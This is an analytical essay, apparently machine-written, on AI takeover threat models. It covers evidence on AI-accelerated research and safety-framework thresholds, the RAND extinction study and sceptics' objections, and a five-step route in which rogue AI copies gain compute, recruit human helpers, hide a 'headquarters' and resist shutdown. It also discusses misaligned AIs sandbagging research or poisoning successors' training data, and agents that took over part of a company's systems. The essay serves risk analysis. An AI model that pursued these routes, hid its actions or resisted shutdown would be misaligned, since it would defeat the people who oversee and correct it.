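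Good's machine by definition beats everyone at every intellectual activity, including persuasion and strategy, so it wouldn't need to improve itself to gain the skills for a takeover. *Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom's bolder claim that an AI with only some narrow skills could use them to produce others. For example, strong AI research skills might let an AI build its own social skills. Intelligence amplification could supply the other five superpowers and, under the limiting-capability rule, would bring forward the arrival of every missing skill.

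Other abilities can also help an AI gain capabilities it lacks. An AI with enough money could pay people to do AI research, and a persuasive one could talk researchers into helping. Both approaches would depend on people who might stop cooperating, which is why AI research ability gets most of the attention.

The argument has five premises:

1. AI can do the whole of AI research.
2. Each improvement speeds up the next one enough to keep the process going.
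3. The gains carry over to persuasion, strategy and physical technology.
4. People don't intervene in time.
5. The resulting systems share misaligned aims.

### Writing code and doing research

Most public evidence for the first premise concerns code. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Anthropic's engineers were each producing about eight times as many lines of code as before 2025. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

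Epoch AI tried to measure the amount of work in the code instead. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor's output for the day would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. These are AI models' estimates of coding time, and they don't measure whether the code was worth writing.

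Faster coding speeds up research by much less than it speeds up coding. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The researcher's work then takes 55 per cent as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because the researcher would still have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to run and work out what the results mean. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's evidence that Claude can do open-ended research is more preliminary than its evidence on code.

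Automation also has stages, which can't be identified from a speed-up alone. AI reaches *adequacy* in a field when work there could continue without any people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people would. A field can depend heavily on machines that are not adequate. Harvests would collapse without tractors and combine harvesters, for example, but those machines would stand idle if nobody operated them.

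Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of progress a year with both people and AI, and 50 without the AI. If progress would stop without the people, AI hasn't reached adequacy. If it would continue at 5 units a year, AI is adequate but far from parity. If it would continue at 60, AI has passed parity. AI doubles the pace of progress in all three cases. Adequacy will also be hard to notice, since no company is likely to hand its research to AI systems that can barely manage it.

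The two stages matter for different takeover routes. A rogue AI that has escaped its developer and has no human researchers to help it needs at least adequacy to keep improving itself. An AI inside a company can benefit from self-improvement much earlier, because people do the work it can't. Some versions of the argument therefore don't require AI to do *all* of AI research.

### How much faster research has become

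METR (2026) ran two trials in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The first trial had 16 developers and used data from February to June 2025. The second began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. In early 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. That autumn it assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and looked at informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up.

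| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | Time per task | 19% longer with AI (likely range: 2% to 39% longer) |
| Second trial, returning developers | Time per task | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
| Second trial, new developers | Time per task | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |
| Survey, early 2026 | Workers' estimates of the value of their work | 1.4 to 2 times as much |
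| Survey, early 2026 | Workers' estimates of their speed | 3 times as fast |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | Staff's estimates of their speed | About 12 times as fast |
| Assessment of Anthropic, October 2026 | Pace at which its models improve | About 2 times the earlier pace |

The slowdown measured in the first trial is out of date, and METR considers the second trial unreliable. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers in the second trial said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided listing any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers refused to take part. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most, and the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one.

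Self-reports are more likely to be too high than too low. METR asked about value as well as speed because AI makes some unimportant work very quick. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, without getting much closer to a result. People also misjudge their own speed, and in the first trial they overestimated the benefit of AI by 40 percentage points on average. Seven people in the survey reported a tenfold or greater change in the value of their work on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change.

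Of these studies, only the assessment of Anthropic looks at the progress of AI itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Anthropic supplied training records, staffing data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but METR did not try those models itself. Including unreleased models matters because a model may help Anthropic's staff build its successor before the public knows the model exists.

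*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the most detailed account. METR used an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. The likely range was 1.5 to 2.8, but this reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Lorica adds that the figure falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies.

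Most of the team estimated that the pace of model improvement had doubled, partly based on non-public evidence, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic said the biggest was probably hiring. By October 2026, METR's subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Taken literally, that implies models would have improved at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution.

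Outsiders can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company told METR were meant to avoid helping other developers speed up. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. The planned offering gave Anthropic a reason to appear to be speeding up. But METR controlled its own conclusions, and the finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic is much better supported than any specific estimate of the speedup.

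### Whether the gains can sustain themselves

A model that speeds up AI research helps produce a better model, which may speed up research further. Yudkowsky describes this as reinvesting intelligence and treats the size of the returns as an open problem. The returns could be too small to keep research accelerating, because researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as labour to think of them, and because each discovery may be harder to make than the last.

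Suppose an AI's first improvement takes 12 months, and each improvement doubles the amount of research labour. The table shows how long the first three improvements take under different assumptions. In the last column, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally and the computing power stays fixed, so doubling the labour makes research only about 1.4 times as fast.

| Work needed for each improvement, compared with the one before | Months if only labour matters | Months if experiments matter equally |
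|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12, 7.2, 4.3 | 12, 10.2, 8.6 |
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8 | 12, 12.7, 13.5 |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27 | 12, 25.5, 54 |

In the middle row, progress speeds up if only labour matters and slows down if experiments matter too, so whether there is an explosion depends on quantities that nobody has measured well. In reality, companies also buy more computing power, and a better researcher, human or AI, may learn more from each experiment.

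Cotra used similar reasoning to estimate how much AI must already be helping. If training compute and better algorithms each supplied half of earlier AI progress, and compute grows as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3. In Cotra's square-root model, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas have also become harder to find during a year of faster progress, which raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times.

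A tenfold gain in this sense is as if every researcher had ten days to work for each day that passed, which is more than having ten times as many staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used the term "serial labor acceleration" for a similar idea and considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely at the time.

Cotra notes that the estimate of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The match is weak support, because METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed overall speed-up. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress, an overall speed-up of 1.3 instead of 2 requires labour to be only about 2.6 times as fast, while a speed-up of 3 requires 25 times.

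The same model implies that a doubled pace won't last by itself. The human workforce grows at about its old rate while discoveries get harder, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks it could rise fast enough for research to accelerate further, and says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's central estimate is right, Greenblatt's forecast was too low, though 1.3 is within the range that METR found unsurprising.

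The argument holds only if the gains from an intelligence explosion last long enough to supply the skills the AI lacks, so an analyst of takeover doesn't have to settle whether the explosion would continue indefinitely.

### Whether the gains carry over to other skills

METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks with results that testers can grade, which are also the easiest tasks to train on. An AI researcher who wanted to build a model that could keep forty human helpers loyal for half a year would first need to know how people react over that period. Skill at designing algorithms wouldn't supply that information, and collecting it takes time.

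The usual reply is that a much better AI could learn from much less data. People learn to persuade from far fewer examples than current models see in training, so better learning methods must be possible. An AI developer that is free to train on its users' conversations also has records that no human persuader ever had. Developers could also train a model against simulated people, though it may learn to persuade the simulation and fail with humans.

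The reply is more convincing for persuasion than for strategy against opponents. Ordinary conversations provide evidence of what persuades people, but there are very few records of how a hidden group of AI agents survived an investigation. Physical technology has a different limit, because prototypes take time to build and test however good the designer is.

Experience at AI companies somewhat supports the objection. Models at Anthropic were already improving faster in the spring of 2026, when METR found agents still weak at strategic judgement and stealth, and judgement still lagged in November. A year of faster research had not closed the gap, so an analyst can't assume that AI will gain the other skills as soon as it becomes good at AI research. Those skills may still have been improving, however, and a large enough gain in general ability might eventually raise them all.

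### People's chances to intervene, and the aims of successors

An AI that improves itself inside a company uses the company's chips, and people can refuse to run its experiments or train its successor. Someone who expects them to refuse can cite Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. The company has also argued that the world should keep the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development.

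A company can want that option and still not use it, especially if it fears that competitors would carry on. Outsiders may also learn too late that there is a reason to act. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version that METR read, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version did not learn how close the figure was to two until November. If research keeps accelerating, more progress will happen during a three-month delay like this one.

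The premise about aims may not hold, because alignment is a problem for AI systems too. A misaligned AI that helps build a more capable successor can't be sure the successor will share its aims. It would be repeating its developers' mistake, and might end up with as little control over its successor as they have over it. An AI that understood this might secretly hold research back.

It could instead improve itself without changing its aims, such as by running more copies or writing better tools, but these might not give it the skill it lacks. It might also accept the risk. In terms of Carlsmith's incentives, an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to lose from a successor with different aims. Some of the sabotage pathways in Anthropic's risk report, such as poisoning the training data of future models, are ways an AI might try to pass on its aims.

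The AI's wishes may not matter much if people direct the research, because a company will train the next model whether or not the current one wants it to. If both models go through the same flawed training, they may end up with similar unintended aims. A takeover does not strictly require the aims to match, since successive models with different misaligned aims could each weaken human control. They would be less dangerous than models with a common aim, because they would have less reason to cooperate and might expose each other.

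### AI research thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks, in which they say what abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger precautions. Anthropic treats automated research as a threat of its own, separate from sabotage. Its threshold once concerned the work of an entry-level researcher, but the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026 has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra sets it out, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

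- It observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly the result of AI automating research, rather than of faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This is closer to the test that Google DeepMind had used, which also looked at the speed of progress. A speed threshold can catch a company that doubles its pace while human researchers still do essential work, which a test for full automation would miss. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI automates research completely.

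Speed is hard to measure, though. In the February report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared later, including the results of its own tests.

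By November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra went further than METR's finding about the early-warning threshold, and concluded from the new assessment that Anthropic had already met both conditions for dramatic acceleration. This conclusion is reasonable but not certain. The policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained earlier rate, whereas METR's baseline included a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the company has to rely heavily on its own judgement to decide whether it has reached the threshold of 2.

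These thresholds can't replace separate tests for persuasion, hacking or strategy, because a model may have dangerous skills without being much use in AI research. Palisade's models could break into a server and install a working copy, which didn't require them to advance AI. METR's own argument that takeover risk is probably low requires a model to fail at rogue replication as well as at automating AI research. The thresholds also don't measure people's growing reliance on AI systems, which drives the gradual scenarios.

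A result above the threshold doesn't show that a model has the other skills. If Cotra is right, Anthropic crossed it while its models were still poor at strategic judgement. Anyone who used the threshold in place of a test of strategy would have overestimated those models, and a regulator who noticed the mistake might later dismiss a more serious warning.

The threshold is more useful for deciding how long the other tests remain valid. If a developer tests for stealth every six months and its models start to improve twice as fast, it has to test every three months to see the same amount of progress between tests. It also has to test models when employees begin to use them, because a model may help build the next one before its public release.

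## Sceptical decompositions and physical-world obstacles

An AI with every skill needed for a takeover would still face practical obstacles. Factories take years to build, servers need electricity that people supply, and anyone who notices a takeover attempt may fight it. Sceptics identify such obstacles by breaking down takeover scenarios. They pick a step that a scenario covers in one sentence, such as "the AIs develop advanced weapons", and ask how long it would take, who would oppose it, what physical limits apply and which people the AI would depend on.

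Sceptics can misuse decomposition as easily as anyone else. Multiplying the probabilities of many doubtful steps drives any estimate towards zero, and finding flaws in the published scenarios does not rule out unlisted routes to takeover. Sceptics' arguments are strongest when they concern an obstacle that most routes share.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, an American research organisation, applied the method to human extinction in a report published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether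 it would try. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived to rebuild.

The team examined three threats commonly considered existential. The table combines Vermeer's account with the verdicts quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Threat | Main quantities | Main obstacle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | More than 12,000 warheads in nine countries | Too few to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
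| Pathogens | A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could revive the species | Some communities would isolate themselves | Possible, but the team couldn't tell how likely |
| Deliberate warming of the planet | A few hundred megatons of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, less than the world's yearly output of plastic | Large-scale production that nobody notices | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

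The report calls the last case "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", so the study is less reassuring than the hypothesis it started from. The hypothesis is also easy to defend because it includes the word "conclusively", and a scenario can be quite likely without being conclusive. In Vermeer's summary, killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible, and it couldn't happen by accident.

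Most of the difficulty is in killing the last survivors. With about 8.2 billion people alive, leaving fewer than 5,000 would mean killing all but one person in every 1.6 million. The report accepts that an attacker might combine several methods, so that one makes up for another's shortcomings. This weakens the conclusion about nuclear weapons, which might contribute to extinction even if they couldn't cause it alone.

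The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it met all four of these requirements:

- It has the aim of causing extinction.
- It controls the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It can persuade people to help and can hide its actions for long enough to succeed.
- It can keep operating without people, because it would have to pursue the survivors after society had collapsed.

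In a fault tree, the four capabilities would sit under an AND gate. The last fits the warming case badly because the gases would stay in the air for centuries whether or not the AI still worked. According to The Sociable, the report's own list of minimum capabilities for that case omits it.

Vermeer opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain risk. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, along with research on AI safety. The first three measures would help against any attacker, and adopting them doesn't require measuring an AI's skills first.

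### Killing everyone or ruling them

Critics of the study replied that conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population. An AI might likewise need only enough force to make people stop resisting. Once in control, it could take its time over anything else, including human extinction, and isolated communities would only delay it. The critics also doubted that human researchers could predict which methods a far more intelligent system would choose.

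They are right that an AI in control wouldn't have to hurry. But the Rotterdam example leaves out most of what brought about the surrender. A German army had already invaded, and the bombers could have destroyed more cities. The figure of 0.01 per cent doesn't include the effort of building that army and air force. An AI would first have to acquire something comparable, or another means of control, and the two sides disagree about whether it could. One reader defended RAND on the grounds that it had deliberately studied only extinction, so bringing in loss of control unfairly changed the standard for judging its work.

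RAND's four requirements change considerably when the outcome is takeover instead of extinction.

| Requirement | For extinction without a prior takeover | For takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To kill everyone | Any aim that power would serve, or none in some gradual scenarios |
| Physical systems | Enough to reach every community on Earth | Enough to stop people from taking back control |
| Persuasion and hiding | Needed until the attack can no longer fail | Needed until people can no longer reverse the outcome, unless they hand over power willingly |
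| Operating without people | Needed to pursue the last survivors | Not needed while people still run the power stations |

An analyst who wants to estimate the risk of extinction therefore needs two branches. In one, an AI kills everyone directly, and RAND's obstacles apply in full. In the other, the AI takes over first and kills everyone later, if at all. A low estimate for the direct branch is little evidence about the other branch.

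Other studies of extinction need similar care when applied to takeover. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify events that kill all or almost all humans, which excludes a takeover that leaves most people alive. *Extinction of the human species* stresses that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live. A takeover, by contrast, might concentrate on a few governments, armies and data centres.

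### What takeover stories leave out

One sceptic argued that three widely read accounts of AI takeover, by Ajeya Cotra, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, give too little detail on how an AI would speed up science, build new weapons and manipulate large groups of people.

The critic pointed out that the number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, without any clear acceleration in scientific or economic progress. Brainpower may not be what research lacks most. Many fields are short of data, which depends on instruments and experiments. AlphaZero mastered the board game Go in about a day by playing against itself, but a scientist can't learn how a new material behaves through self-play.

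The paper count is weak evidence, because universities reward researchers for publishing and discoveries may have become harder to make. Without the extra researchers, progress might have slowed. The point about data is stronger, since more copies of an AI wouldn't make a slow experiment finish sooner.

Weapons also take a long time to build. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years from initial design to full-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Building weapons in secret would be harder still, because the AI would need specialised equipment, raw materials and skilled people. Readers replied that a much better engineer could manage with far fewer experiments, and that simulations might replace some of them. One reader guessed that going from human-level AI to swarms of microscopic robots would take anywhere from a day to five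 years.

This argument depends on how much building and testing an AI's intelligence can replace, which nobody knows. As a made-up example, suppose a weapon takes ten years to design and five to build and test. An AI that designs a hundred times faster still needs 5.1 years, and designing even faster would save almost no more time. If it also needs only a fifth of the building and testing, the total falls to 1.1 years. The sceptic and the reader could therefore agree about how fast the AI thinks and still disagree about how long the weapon would take.

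The critic still doubted that an AI could win loyal followers. Napoleon and Genghis Khan won loyalty partly through personal presence, which an AI working through text or video might lack. A human front man could turn against the AI, and governments could freeze its money. Even Vladimir Putin, who commands a state and an army, has trouble imposing his will. Readers replied that people have often ruled through figureheads, and that models learn social skills from vast numbers of conversations.

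The doubt about where an AI would learn such skills is less convincing now, because in experiments AI-generated content already persuades people as well as human writing does. But changing someone's opinion is much easier than getting that person to take a serious risk, and the AI would still depend on a front man.

### Slow deployment and earned trust

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look for the main obstacles in society. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, or ability to change its environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but deny that power must grow with them. They think writers on superintelligence give up too early on limiting AI's power and so rely on giving it the right aims.

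Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Electricity made little difference to productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because large gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around it. AlphaZero improved through practice in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn from crashes on public roads.

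Organisations also extend trust in stages, so Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the classic story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put a similarly literal-minded system in charge of a factory.

They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. This bears on step 3 of the five-step route, in which the copies win people's help. In some published tests of persuasion, participants had nothing to lose, and in others they had little to lose, such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity. They predict the same for forecasting political events, where chance limits how accurate anyone can be. *AI is not normal technology* disputes both predictions, but concedes that the pair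 are probably closer to right on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

Slow adoption protects well against scenarios in which the wider economy hands power to AI. It protects much less against a rogue deployment inside an AI company. Such a deployment does not depend on other organisations adopting AI, because the company's own staff already use new models before the public does.

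Earned trust has a similar gap. It works best against systems that fail visibly, but a deceptive system might behave well until it has enough access. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that other AI systems can help to solve, and they may be right. But in the cyber tests of 2026, models reached real companies without having earned trust. The essay also leaves out military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs deeper analysis. That is a large omission for a study of takeover, since armies own many of the physical systems that would matter most.

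The argument has become more conditional since 2025. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says the argument holds even if AI learns to improve itself, because many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI. But Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement.

By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, but thought that people and organisations would still set the pace of social change. They also reported a test in which leading AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This agrees with METR's finding that judgement lags behind coding. It does little to support the case that institutions will slow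 AI down, because it is evidence of missing skill, and a better model could write better papers without any institution changing.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Many sceptical arguments concern an AI far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argued that AIs with roughly human abilities could win through numbers. He assumed for the sake of argument that they would cooperate to overthrow humanity, and asked only whether they could succeed.

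His starting point is that training a model takes far more computing power than running it:

number of copies that can run for a year = computing power used for training ÷ computing power needed to run one copy for a year

Using estimates by Cotra, Karnofsky calculated that the developer of the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies. Each could do anything a person working remotely at a computer can do. They would outnumber Google's staff by more than 1,000 to one and equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to buy more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it.

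Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes millions of AI copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million of these copies would match 10 to 100 million people at tasks that depend only on speed. Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may slow them down.

Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by arguing that they could recruit people and operate machines remotely. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack civilisation over the internet. If people threatened to unplug the servers, the AIs would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run safely. Human allies could rent it in their own names, or the AIs could stay on a company's servers and appear to be doing their ordinary work.

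The number of copies that could survive a conflict matters more than the number that exist before it. The hundreds of millions of copies Karnofsky describes would run on machines that their owner can switch off. If running 300 million copies takes all the computing power that trained the model, a headquarters with 1 per cent of that power could run three million. That is still more than the number of people in the American armed forces, but a site with so much hardware would be difficult to hide.

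The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the copies cooperate. Karnofsky uses it to dismiss the hope that AIs belonging to rival companies would keep each other in check. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves without instructions, but they did so to pass a test, not to overthrow humanity. Copies with different owners and tasks might have reasons to expose each other.

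Karnofsky and the sceptics disagree most sharply about slow adoption. He expects people to put AIs in charge of robots, weapons and business decisions because doing so is profitable, which would remove many of the AIs' physical obstacles. If people hold back, he thinks the situation is in many ways *more* dangerous, because a single AI could copy itself with little competition for servers. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same delay would give people time to strengthen their defences. Each could be right about a different route to takeover, since delay makes a gradual handover less likely but may not stop an AI that spreads by breaking into computers.

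### Intelligence, time and numbers

Sceptics raise some obstacles that greater intelligence would overcome, others that patience or more copies of the AI would overcome, and a few that none of these would overcome.

| Obstacle | What could remove it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Poor plans and unconvincing cover stories | Intelligence | More copies don't help if none can recognise a good plan |
| Unknown flaws in software | Intelligence or numbers | One copy's discovery can serve all the others |
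| Too little money or computing power | Time or numbers | Small gains can add up, provided that losses don't exceed them |
| Building and testing new technology | Mostly time | Intelligence may reduce the number of tests, but extra copies can't hurry a slow one |
| Trust that organisations extend in stages | Mostly time | A system can earn trust by behaving well, though a clever one may get round the need for it |
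| Dependence on people for electricity and repairs | Time | The AI needs robots, or continued control over people |
| Events too random for anyone to predict | Neither | Better reasoning can't supply missing information |
| A barrier with no flaw and nobody to deceive | Neither | There is no way through to find |

Few obstacles belong in the last group. Most of those that sceptics stress, such as building factories, testing and slow adoption, would only delay a takeover. A delay prevents a takeover only if people use the time, for example to discover the attempt or improve their defences. Waiting is riskier for an AI that has to spend ten years building weapons in secret, and could make a mistake in that time, than for one that already holds power. That is why the RAND study and its critics reached such different conclusions about the same obstacles.

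Human opposition is hard to place in the table because opponents react to what the AI does. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would agree to help a rogue AI and one in 100 would report it. To find 40 helpers, the AI would have to approach about 40,000 people, and about 400 of them would report it. Approaching that many people would work only if the authorities ignored the reports. A more intelligent AI might be more careful about whom it approached, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, it would gain little by arguing better.

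### Two steps in the light of 2026

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to do much better before it could cause humanity to lose control: plan over long periods, hide its actions, evade oversight, gain access to real-world systems and resist shutdown. Planning and hiding depend mainly on intelligence. People often grant access over time, and resisting shutdown depends on what the AI's opponents do. Steps 2 and 4 of the five-step route involve most of these abilities, and evidence from 2026 is relevant to both steps.

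In step 2, the copies obtain money and computing power. Greater intelligence quickly removed one obstacle, which was breaking into a weakly protected server and installing a model. Claude models rarely passed Palisade's test of this in May 2025 but usually passed it by February 2026, so a sceptic would have been wrong to treat installation as a lasting barrier. Finding suitable machines outside the laboratory looks more like an obstacle that having many copies would overcome, since they can all search at once.

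Money is harder to classify as an obstacle. Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in METR's four-day business test. The obstacle may have been time, if four days is too short for almost any business to earn anything. Or the model may have lacked commercial judgement, and more time would only have let it lose the money. Testers could find out which by giving the same model three months and a better model four days.

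Step 4, resisting shutdown, supports the sceptics more. The agents that METR assessed in spring 2026 lacked the judgement and stealth to withstand an active investigation. Large teams of agents at OpenAI still had this weakness that summer, when they left messages that investigators could read. OpenAI also controlled the machines its agents ran on, so the agents depended on the company for electricity.

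It is less clear whether delay helps the AI or the defenders in step 4. OpenAI had a chance to learn from the first two groups of agents that Patel counted, yet the third still took over part of its systems. If models improve faster than companies repair their defences, sceptics can't rely on delay alone to keep this step difficult.

Neither step requires an AI to build a weapon, a factory or a robot, so the slowest physical obstacles hardly affect them. Those obstacles matter more in step 5, when the copies have to gain lasting control of institutions that people can defend by force. The obstacles will matter less if companies and armies have already connected AI systems to their machinery.
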